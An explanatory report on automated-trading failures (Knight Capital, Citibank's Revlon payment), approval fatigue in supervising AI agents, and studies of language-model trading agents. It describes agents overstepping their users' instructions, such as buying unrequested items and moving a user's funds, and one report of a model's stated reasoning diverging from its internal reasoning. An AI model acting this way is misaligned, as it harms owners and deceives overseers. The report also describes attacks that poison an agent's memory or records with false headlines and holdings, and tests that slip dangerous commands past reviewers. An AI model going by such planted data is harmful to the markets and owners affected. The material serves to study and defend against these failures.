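The SEC's market access rule requires every broker with direct access to a stock exchange to have pre-trade risk controls, which are automatic checks on an order before it reaches the exchange. The broker's software must reject orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates. The size check must cover orders sent over a short period as well as single orders. A cap on each order would have done almost nothing at Knight, where a typical trade involved about 100 shares.

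These controls are hard limits in the sense used here. The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) requires them to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions, so a customer's trading program can't switch them off.

Knight had a limit that should have stopped the trading. When its systems couldn't match a trade to an unfilled customer order, they put the shares in a holding account with a position limit of $2 million. But Knight hadn't connected this limit to the software that sent orders. If all the unwanted positions ended up in that account, they totaled more than 3,000 times the limit.

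Senior staff saw the positions building up when the market opened. Their monitoring screen showed trades only after they had happened, gave no automatic warnings and didn't display the limits, so staff had to know them already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones had come from.

At Knight's average pace, an enforced limit would have acted in under a second:

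| When SMARS stops | Unwanted positions | Loss at 7% |
|---|---|---|
| After 45 minutes, as happened | $6.65 billion | $460 million |
| After 10 minutes | $1.5 billion | $102 million |
| After 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
| At the $2 million limit | $2 million | $140,000 |

The figures in the lower rows are probably too high, because smaller positions would have moved prices less and the trading may have sped up after the failed repair. Knight could still have lost several million dollars even if someone had disconnected SMARS within a minute.

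SMARS also had no check that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. Knight capped the price of some orders at 9.5% above or below the market, but the cap didn't apply to the 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened.

The firm's compliance department had nevertheless concluded that Knight met the rule. Its review largely confirmed that existing controls worked as intended and didn't cover what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks kept using test data from a weekend exercise after trading resumed on Monday. That mistake cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but didn't ask whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

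Knight paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review its software and risk controls. The SEC (2013) announced the case as the first enforcement action under the market access rule. The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, so the loss had already given other brokers a much stronger reason to check their limits.

The SEC adopted the rule requiring brokers to have limits in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. Knight lost the money while the rule was in force, so a legal duty to have limits doesn't guarantee that they work. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026), which proposes limits for AI trading agents, wrongly presents the rule as a response to failures such as Knight's. The paper proposes writing the limits as mathematical statements and rejecting any order that software can't prove to be within them. For Knight, comparing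 two numbers would have been enough, provided that someone had connected the comparison to the orders.

### What carries over to AI agents

SMARS acted on wrong information, treating orders as unfilled after it had filled them. The agent Lobstar Wilde also acted on wrong information when it misread its balance. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of trading agents built on language models, classifies Knight as "a robustness failure with no attacker". In its *Agentic Trading overview*, the broker Robinhood warns customers of a similar risk, that agents can act on incomplete or outdated information.

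Knight's case is less directly comparable to AI agents on speed, because even the accounting agent's 250 calls a minute were slow compared with SMARS. But an agent can write and run a trading program, much as the coding agent in the Bitget complaint wrote code to move its user's funds. The program then trades at full speed, and the error may be in the code the agent wrote or in how the agent installed it.

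Many agents also have wide authority without a firm limit. Of the 22 systems in Wang and Saxena's survey that can place options orders, only 10 enforce a pre-trade limit outside the language model. Among the eight interfaces that brokers provide, three do. The broker Webull's interface contains order-size controls, but the code that checks options orders never uses them. Knight's $2 million limit had the same defect. However, the survey covers public code and documentation, and a broker may apply further checks on its own servers.

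A Robinhood agent puts far less money at risk than Knight's software did. InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* reports that an agent can use only the funds a customer has put in a separate account. According to Robinhood figures cited by Finder, about 200,000 customers had opened such accounts and traded more than $1.6 billion through them. That is about $8,000 of trades per customer, and the balances may be smaller because an agent can trade the same money repeatedly. Knight's software built up positions worth four times the $1.6 billion in 45 minutes. Customers can also disable a Robinhood agent instantly, according to Robinhood (2026), but they first have to notice that something is wrong.

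SMARS also erred differently from a language model. Given the same order and code, it did the same thing every time, so one test order sent to each server with the flag set to "yes" would have exposed the fault. A language model can handle an order correctly in a hundred tests and get it wrong in the next one, which makes testing before launch less reliable. It could also do better than SMARS in some situations. For example, an agent that read 97 emails about a function its owner had retired might well have asked someone about them.

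### Which agents the trading rules cover

The market access rule applies to AI agents' orders if they reach a stock exchange through a broker. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that the controls cover every order, whether a person or a computer enters it. If any electronic system is involved in carrying out the trade, the checks must be automatic. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, also treats its rules as technology-neutral, according to the law firm Debevoise's summary, *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) notes that the EU also requires pre-trade limits and kill switches for algorithmic trading.

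Since Knight's failure, US markets have added a mechanism called limit up-limit down, which blocks trades in a stock outside a band around its recent price. It might have slowed Power Peg in the stocks whose prices moved most, though not in those that moved only a little.

These rules give an agent's owner limited protection. The credit thresholds are meant to limit the broker's exposure, and a customer can lose a whole account without exceeding them. The market access rule doesn't cover ordinary futures contracts. It also doesn't cover the wallet transfers, cloud bills and emailed promises in the earlier cases, so an owner who wants a limit on those has to set one or rely on the service provider.

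Members of Congress weren't sure what brokers must do, even for shares. In June 2026, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other House members asked the SEC in a letter whether it had required or recommended limits on funding, positions and order sizes for trading by agents. They also asked whether using an outside agent reduces a broker's obligations to the customer.

### Knight as a forecast

In *The origins of an incident*, McCallum (2023) calls Knight's story a warning to every company that uses software, AI or other automation in a highly connected environment. McCallum argues that large failures usually come from several small problems that happen to coincide. Knight lost the money only because three unremarkable things combined: a new type of order, some reused code and an incomplete installation.

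AI agents can now contribute to that kind of coincidence without trading anything. The agents in the PocketOS and Amazon cases were working on their owners' servers, and an agent installing trading software could miss one server out of eight, as Knight's technician did. The trading program would still follow fixed rules, and the loss could be as large as Knight's. This is the most convincing reason to treat the case as a forecast, because a trading firm would only have to let an agent do routine technical work and fail to check the result.

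A trading firm might also give an agent direct control of its orders. In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech, Breeden (2026) reports that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but warns that this could change quickly. She also considers it unrealistic to rely on a person to oversee every action an agent takes. Professional traders expect slower change, according to *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026). They cite the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships, though they also have an interest in protecting their jobs.

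As long as firms hold back, the agents that trade mostly have small accounts, and a single agent can't lose close to $460 million. A fault shared by many accounts could, in principle, cause a loss that large. Spread over Robinhood's 200,000 agent accounts, Knight's loss would be $2,300 per account. But many of those accounts may hold less than that, and the fault would have to affect nearly all of them before anyone stopped it.

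The Knight Capital case is evidence of how large a loss from automated trading can be, but it can't show how likely such a loss is. People remember the case because it was extreme, and automated systems trade every day without losing hundreds of millions of dollars. A firm with billions of dollars in buying power can lose hundreds of millions within an hour if its software trades on incorrect information and no working limit covers its total exposure. The same would be true if the software were an AI agent.

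*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting market action, to give people and other systems time to respond. Knight's staff had almost 90 minutes between the first email and the market's opening. A delay would also require someone assigned to review the pending orders, or software that blocks them until a person has reviewed them.

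## Citibank, 2020: a $900 million payment error that three people approved

On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to pass on about $7.8 million in interest to the lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company, but it also sent them roughly $894 million of its own money. Unlike Knight Capital's trades, this payment was checked by three people before it took effect, but they missed the error. That makes the case a useful control, although no AI agent was involved.

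### An interest payment entered as a full repayment

Revlon borrowed $1.8 billion in 2016 and didn't have to repay it until September 2023. Citibank collected Revlon's payments and distributed them to the lenders. In August 2020, five of the lenders were exchanging their shares of this loan for shares of a newer one. Revlon owed those five interest up to the day of the exchange and, for administrative convenience, decided to pay the other lenders their interest too.

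*In re Citibank August 11, 2020* (2022), the Second Circuit's appeal opinion, explains how such a modest payment put the whole loan at risk. Citibank used a program called Flexcube. The easiest way to make the payment, and perhaps the only one, was to record in Flexcube that Revlon was repaying the entire loan, which triggered interest payments to all the lenders. The user then had to direct the principal to a "wash account", which kept the money inside the bank. Staff could afterwards set up the loan again without the five departing lenders.

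A reviewer would therefore expect to see a repayment of $894 million on the screen. A figure that large would normally be the clearest warning of an error, but here it was correct.

Flexcube sent payments out of the bank by default. To keep the principal in the bank, the user had to enter the wash account in three fields, labelled FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL. Citibank's manual included this instruction, but the labels suggest that PRINCIPAL alone determines where the principal goes.

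### What the three reviewers saw

Citibank's "six-eye" procedure required one person to enter the payment, another to check it and a third to approve it. Judge Jesse Furman, who tried the case, found that all three men believed the PRINCIPAL field was enough.

| Reviewer | What he saw | Why it looked right |
|---|---|---|
| Santhosh Ravi, who entered the payment | Three fields, of which he set only PRINCIPAL to the wash account | The label matched his instruction to send the principal there |
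| Arokia Raj, who checked it | The wash account in the PRINCIPAL field and, on releasing the payment, a warning that funds would leave the bank | The entry matched the instruction, and the interest was supposed to leave |
| Vincent Fratta, who approved it | Raj's note that the principal was set to the wash account | This was what the bank intended, and he too thought one field was enough |

Fratta replied: "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."

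The warning didn't include an amount, so Raj would have seen the same message if Ravi had filled in all three fields. A warning that about $902 million was leaving the bank would have been much harder to accept.

The three reviews were also less independent than they looked. If each reviewer misses one error in ten, independently of the others, all three will miss only one error in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if all three have learned the same wrong rule, the extra reviews add no protection against the errors it causes.

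Revlon's $7.8 million for the interest had arrived at 4:54 that afternoon. Citibank could also have caught the error with a program that compared this amount with the $902 million about to go out, and blocked any payment to the lenders larger than what Revlon had supplied. Nobody would have needed to understand Flexcube's fields for this check to work.

### More than two years to recover the money

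Citibank discovered the error the next day and asked for the principal back. According to the law firm Choate (2022), some lenders agreed to return about $385 million, but others refused to return the rest, which was more than $500 million.

The refusal isn't surprising, because investors believed Revlon was deeply insolvent and shares of the loan were trading at 20% to 30% of face value. Most of the managers who kept the money had also just authorised a lawsuit accusing Revlon and Citibank of improperly removing the loan's collateral. The suit was filed about twenty hours after the transfers.

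People who receive money by mistake usually have to return it, as Judge Park (2022) notes in a separate opinion in the appeal. New York law makes an exception, called discharge for value, that lets some creditors keep money they are owed even if it was sent by mistake. Claims Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken $500 Million Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022) summarises the lenders' argument that Citibank had paid exactly what Revlon owed and that they had no reason to think a sophisticated bank would make such an error. In February 2021 Furman ruled that the lenders could keep the money.

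The appeal court overturned his decision in September 2022. It held that the exception didn't apply because the lenders had notice of the mistake and weren't entitled to repayment for another three years. According to the ruling, as quoted by the law firm Kelley Drye, returning the money would leave the lenders "exactly where they contracted to be". Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* reports that Citibank had settled with all ten lenders by 16 December.

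If the first ruling had stood, Citibank might have been able to take the lenders' place and claim the $500 million from Revlon. That claim was worth $100 million to $150 million at the loan's market price, so the realised loss would have been $350 million to $400 million. After the appeal, most of the disputed money presumably came back. Citibank still had legal costs and had gone 28 months without the money, which would have cost nearly $12 million even at a funding rate of 1% a year. The error also contributed to large fines and orders from regulators and to the removal of the chief executive, according to *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’* (Gandel and Franklin, Financial Times, 2025).

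Citibank couldn't reverse the wire transfers on its own, but it could recover the money because it knew every recipient and could sue those who refused to return it. The recipient of the tokens from Grok's wallet returned most of the funds only after amateur investigators identified him. The law on mistaken payments may well cover cryptocurrency too, but a court order is of little use if the recipient can't be identified or has already spent the money.

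After the 2021 ruling, banks began adding clauses to loan agreements that require lenders to return mistaken payments, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2022). A business could improve its chances of recovering a mistaken payment by asking its regular suppliers to accept a similar clause in advance. Without one, a firm whose AI agent paid a $4,800 invoice twice might spend more on a lawsuit than it could recover.

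### The $81 trillion credit

In April 2024 a later check caught a much larger error at the same bank. Gandel and Franklin report that Citi's sanctions screening had stopped four transactions totalling $280 meant for a customer's escrow account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system. The technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen, where the amount field already contained 15 zeros. The employee should have deleted the zeros but didn't, and credited the account with $81 trillion.

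A second official checked the transaction and missed the error too. A third employee caught the error 90 minutes after the transaction was posted, after noticing a problem with the bank's account balances. Citi reversed the credit several hours later.

This third check monitored entries after they were posted. It worked because the entry was between two of Citi's own ledger accounts, so Citi could reverse it without anyone's consent. Citi said its controls would also have stopped any money from leaving the bank. If Citibank had discovered the Revlon error after 90 minutes, it would still have needed the lenders to return the money.

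The third employee also had different information, because the balances showed the error's effect on the whole bank, while the official who checked the payment had to notice the wrong amount in a transaction. A hard limit on the amount could have caught the error even earlier, since no bank has $81 trillion.

Citi had 10 near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 in 2023. In each case, the bank processed the wrong amount but recovered the money.

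### Approving an agent's requests by habit

Citibank's reviewers misunderstood a single payment, while people who supervise AI agents often judge dozens of requests in a session, nearly all of them harmless. Many eventually stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how Anthropic measured the effect in 1,053 paid testers. The testers used the company's coding agent in a test environment without knowing which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

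An automated check, in which a language model reviews each command, blocked 89% of the same commands. It missed six that a tester caught, so adding the human reviewers would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. The result supports a product that Anthropic sells. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake, and an accountant approving payments from her own firm's account would probably be more careful. The automated check did worse on real cases, missing 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

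In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. Most of these requests are probably safe, so approving them isn't necessarily careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, which suggests they read a request more closely when it describes a whole task.

Many users admit to approving permission requests by habit. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The true figures may be worse, since people tend to overstate their own diligence.

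Approving actions by habit has contributed to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, actions had gone ahead under automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of approval requests per session. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do. Because the reports cover only failures, they don't show how often review succeeds.

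People without a software background also approve spending they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's instructions. Of the 34 people who had to approve every action, 32.4% allowed the agent to buy a $25 airport lounge pass and 35.3% allowed $12 of travel insurance. They approved 40.3% of the unrequested actions overall. Some may have decided they wanted the insurance, and nobody was spending real money, so not every approval was a mistake.

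Yan also tested whether setting rules in advance helps. Another 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending information, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most of the decisions for later. When the agent then asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 66.8% of the time. They may have relied on their rules to protect them, though the study doesn't establish this.

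### Requests that people can judge

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) argues that a better display helps. In one of its examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the reviewer can recognise the problem only by knowing where the contents came from.

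The experiment gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's restrictions. Each volunteer saw one of four displays:

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's restrictions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
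| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The benefit of arranging that information around the consequence is uncertain, because the estimated effect ranges from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Even with the best display, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, although half the requests they saw were unsafe. They would probably do worse at work, where only one request in a thousand might be unsafe.

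Hossain and colleagues take the details from a log of the agent's tool calls, not from the agent's own description, but Fratta relied on Raj's note about where the principal was going.

Reviewers can also work hard and still check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised coding agents. These supervisors ran tests and inspected results but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

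Correcting an error also has to be easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. A payment screen that lets a clerk approve with one click but requires a written explanation to refuse would therefore encourage approval.

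Apart from an experiment comparing autonomous trading with trading that required human approval, this evidence mostly concerns code, files and small simulated purchases, but it gives a rough idea of the time a business would need. At 33 seconds per request, a clerk would spend more than nine hours approving 1,000 payments. If software passed on only the 20 with a new payee or an unusual amount, approving them would take 11 minutes, leaving the clerk time to compare each one with the original purchase order.

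## Trading agents in experiments, and the possibility of market-wide losses

Experiments can rerun the same trading period to show what an agent would have done with correct data, which is impossible after a real incident. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) ran trading agents through the same month of share prices with true and with false information. One agent lost 61% of its simulated money because it had a wrong record of its own holdings. Experiments can also put hundreds of agents into one market. This is the main way to study market-wide losses, since none of the agent incidents in the earlier sections caused any.

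### A wrong record of the agent's own shares

TradeTrap replays October 2025 prices for about 100 shares from the NASDAQ-100 index. Each agent starts with $5,000 and pays no trading fees. TradeTrap tests two agent designs but doesn't name the language model behind them. An "adaptive" agent chooses its own tools and steps, while a "procedural" agent always analyses the market, then decides, then places its orders.

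In one test, the team changed the holdings that the agent read before each decision but left the true trading log alone. Each time, the procedural agent read that it still owned shares, so it kept selling. Once it had sold everything, each further sale was a short sale of shares it didn't own. Short positions lose money when prices rise, as they did that month, and the agent's kept growing. The account finished down 61.02%, and at one point it was down 91.97% from its peak.

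An ordinary broker would have intervened long before that. The agent's positions averaged about 6.5 times the value of its account, and brokers demand collateral for short sales and close positions when it runs out. The result shows how far an agent can go when it acts on a false belief without limits, but it is a poor guide to what would happen in a customer's account. A rule in code against selling more shares than the broker's records show in the account would have blocked the first short sale.

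The adaptive agent received the opposite false record, in which its holding of one share was always zero. It bought the share again after every purchase, much as Knight's software kept trading without a count of the shares it had bought. But the price rose, and the agent did better than it had with correct data:

| What the team falsified | Adaptive agent's return | Procedural agent's return |
|---|---|---|
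| Nothing | 7.81% | About 1% |
| The instructions, with market signals reversed | 0.89% | 0.57% |
| The saved history of trades | 1.88% | −0.17% |
| The current holdings | 9.83% | −61.02% |

These returns cover a single month, so they depend heavily on luck. They also don't always show how much an agent's behaviour changed. With reversed instructions, the adaptive agent made 391 trades instead of 47 and at one point had nearly all its money in one share, but it ended with a small profit.

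Human approval would have helped only if the approver saw the broker's figures, because every short sale would have looked in the agent's own record like an ordinary sale of shares the account held.

### Bad bets with real money

The adaptive agent profited from an error, and an agent can also lose money without making one, so the final balance doesn't show whether the agent made a bad bet or took an erroneous action. In a bad bet, the agent knows what it owns and what it is buying, but the price moves the wrong way. In an erroneous action, the agent misreads its data or instructions, or sends a different order from the one it decided on.

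This limits what anyone can learn from Alpha Arena, a trading contest between AI models that used real money. Nof1, which organised the contest, gave six leading models $10,000 each, the same instructions and only numerical market data, according to *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. The models traded crypto perpetuals without human intervention. These are contracts on a cryptocurrency's price that have no expiry date and let a trader bet several times the deposit.

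The first season ended on 3 November 2025, after just over two weeks. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists final balances from $12,231 for Qwen3 Max down to $4,126 for GPT-5. Together, the six accounts fell from $60,000 to $42,298, a loss of about 30%. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts ChatGPT's loss at 63%, while ForkLog's balance implies 59%.

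The models saw only numbers, so false headlines can't have caused these losses, but some models may have misread their positions. Each model gave a justification and a confidence score with every trade, but these don't settle whether it did. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, report that the confidence scores didn't track performance and that, in one test, a model's visible reasoning differed from its internal reasoning. It would be better to compare the position a model was acting on at each order with the exchange's record, which for this contest is public on a blockchain.

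Losses were smaller in a longer contest. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events such as sports results and tomorrow's temperature. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all since superseded. Over 57 days from 12 January 2026, every model lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of its money. The average loss was 22.6%, and the six models together lost about $13,600. On Polymarket, a similar market where the models could search for their own bets, they lost an average of 1.1% over the last four weeks.

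Code in *Prediction Arena* limited each position to 15% of the account and ruled out borrowing, so no model could lose more than its $10,000. The limits worked, but the models still lost money. To prevent these losses, a person approving each bet would have needed to forecast better than the model, which is much harder than noticing a wrong balance.

Trading with real money makes an experiment more realistic. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) points out that simulated trading can't reproduce the fees, execution conditions and counterparties that Alpha Arena's models faced. In that paper's own study, 483 of the 2,627 positions involved real orders, and the other 2,144 were simulated using live prices.

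### From a false headline to two orders

False information from outside can also enter an agent's records and stay there. Ren and colleagues describe a hypothetical nine-day case. On Day 1, an agent reads an altered headline about an upgrade for the chipmaker Nvidia and saves a note that the company's outlook is positive. On Day 3 it reads the note and buys 2,000 shares, and on Day 5 it reads it again and orders another 1,000.

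The Day 5 order passes a coded check that the holding stays within its limit of 3,000 shares, and the head of the trading desk approves it. The broker can fill only 800 of the 1,000 shares. The agent's record now shows 3,000 shares but the broker's shows 2,800, which adds a second error to the first. A review begins only after a loss on Day 9.

The human check failed because nothing about the order itself looked wrong. The agent stated that the upgrade signalled a higher price and gave its confidence as 90%. To catch the error, the desk head would have had to ask where the upgrade came from and search the original news feed, which never carried it. The agent's software could have made this easier by saving a link to the headline with the note and showing it beside the order.

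The reviewers need the same link to repair the damage. They trace the Day 5 order back through the note to the headline, then look for every other order based on the note. They find the Day 3 purchase this way and leave an unrelated bond trade on Day 4 alone. They also have to delete the note, or the agent may buy more Nvidia shares on Day 10.

A reviewer could test whether the headline caused the Day 5 purchase by rerunning the decision without it. But one rerun proves little, because a language model can decide differently on identical inputs. Ren and colleagues cite an experiment in which the most advanced models repeated their decisions between 50% and 96% of the time. The reviewer would have to rerun the decision many times, both with and without the headline.

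If Nvidia's price had risen, no loss would have triggered a review, and the false note would have stayed in the agent's memory. In another experiment the survey covers, 69% of fake news items reached an agent's decision and 26.7% changed the trade.

### One agent with and without approval

Zhang (2026), in *AllPath*, compares human approval with automatic operation on the same trading agent. From August 2026, the agent traded simulated money using live prices. Every night it used Claude Opus 5 to review that day's trading and proposed changes to its own trading rules.

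From 11 to 27 August, Zhang had to approve each change. The agent proposed six, and Zhang approved four and rejected two. For the next five weeks, changes took effect automatically if they passed checks in code. The agent made 56 changes this way, and the checks rejected none. The checks tested only whether a proposal was well formed, started from the current version of the rules and left the agent's authority unchanged.

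Two vetoes prove very little. In both cases the agent wanted to buy more of a chip company's shares after the price had risen, and Zhang believed that such shares move in cycles and would get cheaper again. These were disagreements about a bet, and the paper doesn't report who turned out to be right. Two vetoes in six proposals are consistent with a long-run veto rate anywhere from about 4% to 78%. Zhang also built the system, had no money at stake and wrote down the reasons for the vetoes only weeks later. The paper therefore doesn't claim that either arrangement is safer.

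When the agent didn't need prior approval, Zhang reviewed its work afterwards. The agent added 19 rules on its own during those five weeks, and Zhang removed 11 of them, after a median of eight days. In a real account, the agent could have traded on a bad rule until Zhang removed it.

The errors Zhang found in the system's records are better evidence for this topic than the vetoes. In one case, the broker's software reported that a request had succeeded but gave no order number. The agent's software recorded the order as submitted, and five single-use rules were used up on trades that never existed. In another case, all four strategies that looked active were still marked as drafts, so their stop-losses (rules to sell if the price falls to a set level) didn't run for days, even though every page displayed the strategies normally.

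Approving orders in advance would not have caught either error, because the false records came after the orders and the inactive stop-losses produced no orders to approve. Zhang found both errors by inspecting the system, then changed the software so that it rejects replies without an order number and labels any strategy it isn't monitoring.

The agent found another serious error itself. One of its strategies recorded a holding's share of the portfolio as a decimal, such as 0.2 for 20%, but compared it with a limit of 12, meaning 12%. No share written as a decimal could reach 12, so the limit could never stop a purchase. The agent proposed a correction during its nightly review, and Zhang approved it.

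### Four measures of robustness

Many published designs for trading agents lack even a faulty limit. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* introduces a rating method, FARSIGHT, and applies it to 15 academic designs. It has four measures of robustness in a crash:

- Foresight is the ability to detect warning signs, such as unusual volatility, before prices collapse.
- Rapid reaction requires a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model.
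- Loss containment covers stop-losses and limits on positions.
- Recovery means returning to stable operation after the crash.

No design earned full credit on any of these, and the designs earned no credit in 39 of the 60 ratings. A halt needs its own code partly because of slow reaction times. TradingAgents, the most widely used design, took more than four minutes per decision even in its fastest configuration. None of the seven designs with published code enforces a stop-loss or position limit outside the language model.

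The ratings apply to papers and published code, so they are weak evidence about the products people use. A low rating means a paper doesn't describe a safeguard, but a company using the design could add one. None of the seven published programs can place an order with a broker until someone connects it to one, and whoever does that can add the limits in the same place.

### The false tweet of April 2013

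The missing safeguards matter more when many agents react to the same news. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. US share prices dropped sharply, then recovered within minutes once the story proved false. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* puts the temporary fall in market value at $136 billion.

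The $136 billion is a notional loss, which counts every share at the lower price even though most owners didn't sell. People who sold during the dip had realised losses, and those who bought from them gained. The sellers' losses must have totalled far less.

How much of the fall was due to automated trading is less certain. The paper attributes the fall to automated systems that acted on one unverified headline, but doesn't analyse the trades. Software was probably important, since few people can read a post and sell shares within seconds. But human traders could also see the tweet, and a program that follows prices might have sold without processing it. Today's AI agents didn't exist at the time.

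The paper also tested how three current models, each holding 300 shares, would respond to the tweet. DeepSeek V4 Flash sold in 99% of cases and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 96%. GPT-5.6 Luna nearly always held, usually because the news was unconfirmed.

For this test, the researchers had replaced "Barack Obama" with "the President". With the original name, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. Gemini apparently recognised a famous hoax from its training data and had no general ability to spot hoaxes, including the new ones an attacker would write.

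### Breeden's warning

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, described how AI agents could cause a similar problem in the speech she gave on 30 June 2026 at a European Central Bank forum in Sintra. Breeden's argument, with one step that she leaves implicit, is:

1. Trading firms may soon let AI agents devise and carry out trading strategies.
2. Those agents may respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers.
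3. They would then buy or sell at about the same time (the implicit step).
4. In a market already under stress, this could amplify the rise or fall in prices.

She adds that the danger is greater if agents' objectives drift from their original goals or from public policy. In the speech, she warns of a possible event and gives no example of AI agents having caused one.

The evidence on whether agents respond similarly is mixed. In Alpha Arena, six models with the same data and instructions had results ranging from a 22% gain to a 59% loss. But thousands of customers may use the same model, and different models can share a weakness. Ren and colleagues cite Federal Reserve experiments in which AI agents followed the crowd less than humans did, but also a study in which most models copied whatever analyst rating they were shown, even a fake one. No study in their survey measures this kind of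 herding among agents in a live market, although Alpha Arena's public trades would make that possible.

Similar decisions are also harmless if the orders are small or spread out. The last two steps of Breeden's argument hold only if the agents trade enough, and fast enough, to overwhelm the people and programs on the other side of their trades.

### Four hundred agents and one fake headline

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* tests those steps in a simulated market with one stock, worth $100 a share. Each agent manages 300 shares for a different investor and makes a decision every four minutes. The researchers first measured how often each of the three models sold in various situations, then gave the simulated agents the same probabilities of selling. Other simulated traders buy when the price is below $100 and sell when it is above.

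A fake headline then reports that regulators are investigating the company. The price fell by at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 agents based on DeepSeek, in 92% of runs with 200, and in every run with 300. The agents sold all their shares in single orders within about four minutes, faster than the other traders could buy them.

The price recovered within minutes, but the agents had already sold most of their shares at a discount. With 400 agents, the average investor ended up 5.2% worse off than if they had held the shares, or about $1,560 on a $30,000 investment. Anyone else who sold during those minutes would have lost money too, which makes the loss market-wide. No agent misread its account or exceeded a limit on its authority.

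The researchers also tested a crash that starts elsewhere, when a large seller drives the price down by 9.2%. DeepSeek agents tend to sell after a steep fall if they are already losing money, and 400 of them almost doubled the drop. The table gives the average of the deepest falls in each set of runs:

| Market | Fake headline | Crash that starts elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 9.2% |
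| 400 DeepSeek agents, no safeguards | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Agents act only on news that a second source confirms | 0.1% | 17.3% |
| Code stops an agent after a 3% loss | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Code freezes agents' new orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| The exchange pauses trading | 8.2% | 12.9% |

Checking a second source prevents the crash set off by the headline but can't help when agents react to the price itself. Freezing orders works in both cases because it doesn't depend on why the price is falling, but it sometimes stops trading unnecessarily. In an hour without any shock, the code froze the DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average.

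The loss limit works only because it stops the agent from trading. An ordinary stop-loss sells the shares instead, which seems prudent for one account but can make a price fall much worse if hundreds of accounts do it. When each agent had a stop-loss at 3%, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks. The first sales lowered the price enough to trigger more stop-losses, whose sales triggered others.

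### Would this happen in a real market?

Mixing models, as real markets may do, did not reliably prevent crashes in the simulation. With 200 agents split among all three models, the market still crashed in 92% of headline runs, because all three models tend to sell on that headline. Mixing them helped more when something other than the headline started the crash, reducing the fall with 400 agents from 17.3% to 12.8%. GPT-5.6 Luna doesn't sell on price movements alone, so a third of the agents didn't join the selling.

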